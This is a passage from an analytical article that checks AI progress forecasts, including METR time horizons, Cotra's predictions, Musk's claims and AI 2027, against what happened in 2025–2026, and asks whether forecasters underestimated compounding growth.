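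Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra decided that her earlier guess of 24 hours was much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

METR's November estimate of 27 hours fits Cotra's abandoned January forecast better than her revised guess. Another six weeks of growth at METR's rate would bring it to about 35 hours, which is above her January median but within her range. The revised guess looks too high, although METR's new tasks are harder, and models might have scored above 27 hours on more tasks like the old ones. Cotra seems to have been right that growth was fast. The error probably came from compounding that growth from the 12-hour estimate, which was very noisy.

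She also made ten predictions about specific achievements, five that she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and five that she thought 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August:

| Area | 80% prediction | 20% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: no |
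| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: no |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: no |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: no |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

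Cotra thinks these milestones arrived 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number reached is little evidence of this, because her probabilities add up to five by December, or about three by mid-August if spread evenly over the year, and about three had happened. The stronger evidence is that mathematics was far ahead of her predictions. She also points out that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

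### Projections that were too high

In April 2024, Elon Musk cited tenfold growth in AI hardware to predict that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He repeated the prediction in late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. No such AI existed by the end of 2025.

Musk's argument goes from the growth of an input to a comparison with people without showing how one leads to the other. With Hoffmann's constants, ten times the training compute still leaves 70% of the reducible loss, and no formula converts the remaining loss into a fraction of human intelligence. Even if Musk had been exactly right about the chips, he would have had no basis for the date. There is also no agreed test for "smarter than any human". In 2026 AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, but Cotra judged that it was still nowhere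 near able to plan a wedding.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses, including Musk's. The other three misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad in 2025. Taken alone, this list would suggest that AI forecasts are mostly hype, the opposite of what Todd's review would suggest. But the Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention have a reason to name an early date.

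Some wrong predictions have nothing to do with growth rates. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, largely by adding up growth in compute and efficiency. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post named after the essay, graded eight of the essay's main predictions. Three were on track, four were undecided or too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

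### AI 2027, item by item

AI 2027 contains an unusually large number of checkable predictions, and its authors have graded them publicly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) convert each prediction into a pace relative to the scenario. At a pace of 0.5, for example, something the scenario placed two months ahead took four months.

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
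|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| $38 billion of annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI that finds software flaws as well as the fictional Agent-2, early 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview, about a year early |

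The figures for September 2026 are from Todd. The comparison with Agent-2 is from *AI 2027 Tracker*, a separate scorecard.

Many forecasters overestimated how well models would score on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, but Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that any company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out before the scenario did.

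Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team had published, because that curve contained an error. The first figure is a fair test of the model, while the second is a fair test of the projection readers saw.

The overall grade depends on how you average the predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

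The total in *AI 2027 Tracker* also depends on which predictions are included. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 22 were only starting to come true or couldn't be tested yet. Without those 22, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7, an important milestone that AI 2027 had placed five months later. In August, even the team's own most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

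The people who wrote one of the most aggressive scenarios were later surprised by how fast AI was progressing. A retrospective by the forecasting company FutureSearch describes how their dates had first drifted towards FutureSearch's own, much later forecast of 2032, then moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for that reversal. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI, from three years to one. That second change reflects his judgement about work rather than measured growth, yet it alone removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at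 his new rate.

None of these grades covers how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI 2027 greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. The data from OpenAI and Google support him when length is measured at an 80% success rate.

### Did people underestimate compounding?

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity grows when it compounds. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step and has gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Someone who keeps adding the last increase of 4 expects it to reach 28 after five more steps, but it reaches 256.

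In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people underestimate exponential growth. They gave subjects exponentially growing series as numbers and graphs and asked them to continue the series by intuition. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

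Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) linked it to borrowing more and saving less. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found in 2020 that Americans tended to think of the early spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear.

This bias does not seem to explain most of the shortfall in the AI forecasts. The seven-month projection was calculated with a formula, which compounds correctly, and it was still too low by a factor of nearly four. Cotra's arithmetic in January was also correct, but she gave limited weight to a faster rate.

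GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes when it came out in August 2025, the month Todd joined the panel. As a rough check, doubling that every seven months, as the old trend implied, gives about 2.4 hours at the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast 3 hours. If they made that forecast around the time GPT-5 came out, they weren't underestimating compound growth. Models then reached 3 hours in about eight months, doubling every 2.9 months, though METR's change of tasks in January may explain part of the faster growth.

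An older forecast failed for the same reason. In 2020 Cotra modeled when AI would become transformative, using comparisons with the human brain. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing power. But she had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. She had based the 30% figure mainly on a paper about an easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

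Bias toward straight-line thinking may have affected forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He's about right in terms of odds, which roughly double in both cases. Someone who expects scores to rise by a constant number of points will forecast much too low while scores are still small. The public may also have assumed linear growth, but a low forecast can equally come from assuming a low growth rate, and the forecast alone doesn't show which assumption was made.

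Todd puts more weight on the growth rate. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. This hedge was reasonable and worked well for time horizons, but it failed badly on FrontierMath. So most of the misses whose causes can be separated seem to come from a change in the growth rate, or a wrong estimate of it, more than from errors in compounding.

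### Many forecasts, few independent tests

The forecasts that proved too low are less independent than they look. The same few models raised the time horizons, the mathematics scores and the companies' revenue, so a single acceleration made many forecasts too low together. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same forecasters would have been too high on nearly everything. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress can't establish that forecasters are generally too cautious about AI. By comparison, Nagy and colleagues had at least ten years of data on each of 62 technologies, and even their cases weren't fully independent.

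How accurate a projection looks also depends on when it is graded. Cotra's projection of 24 hours looked hopeless in February and reasonable in November. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of AI 2027's graders wrote that company valuations had moved at 44% of the predicted pace when the team scored them, but were about on trend a few months later.

The comparison also depends on which forecasts get scored. Todd, Cotra and the AI 2027 team all graded their own, which takes some courage but leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Other people's forecasts mostly get attention if they were strikingly right or badly wrong, and rarely if they were only slightly off.

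The total score for a series of predictions is hard to interpret, even when every prediction is graded. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions and counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its publishers warn against comparing the 53% hit rate with a coin flip, because most of the predictions were of unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen would also have scored well.
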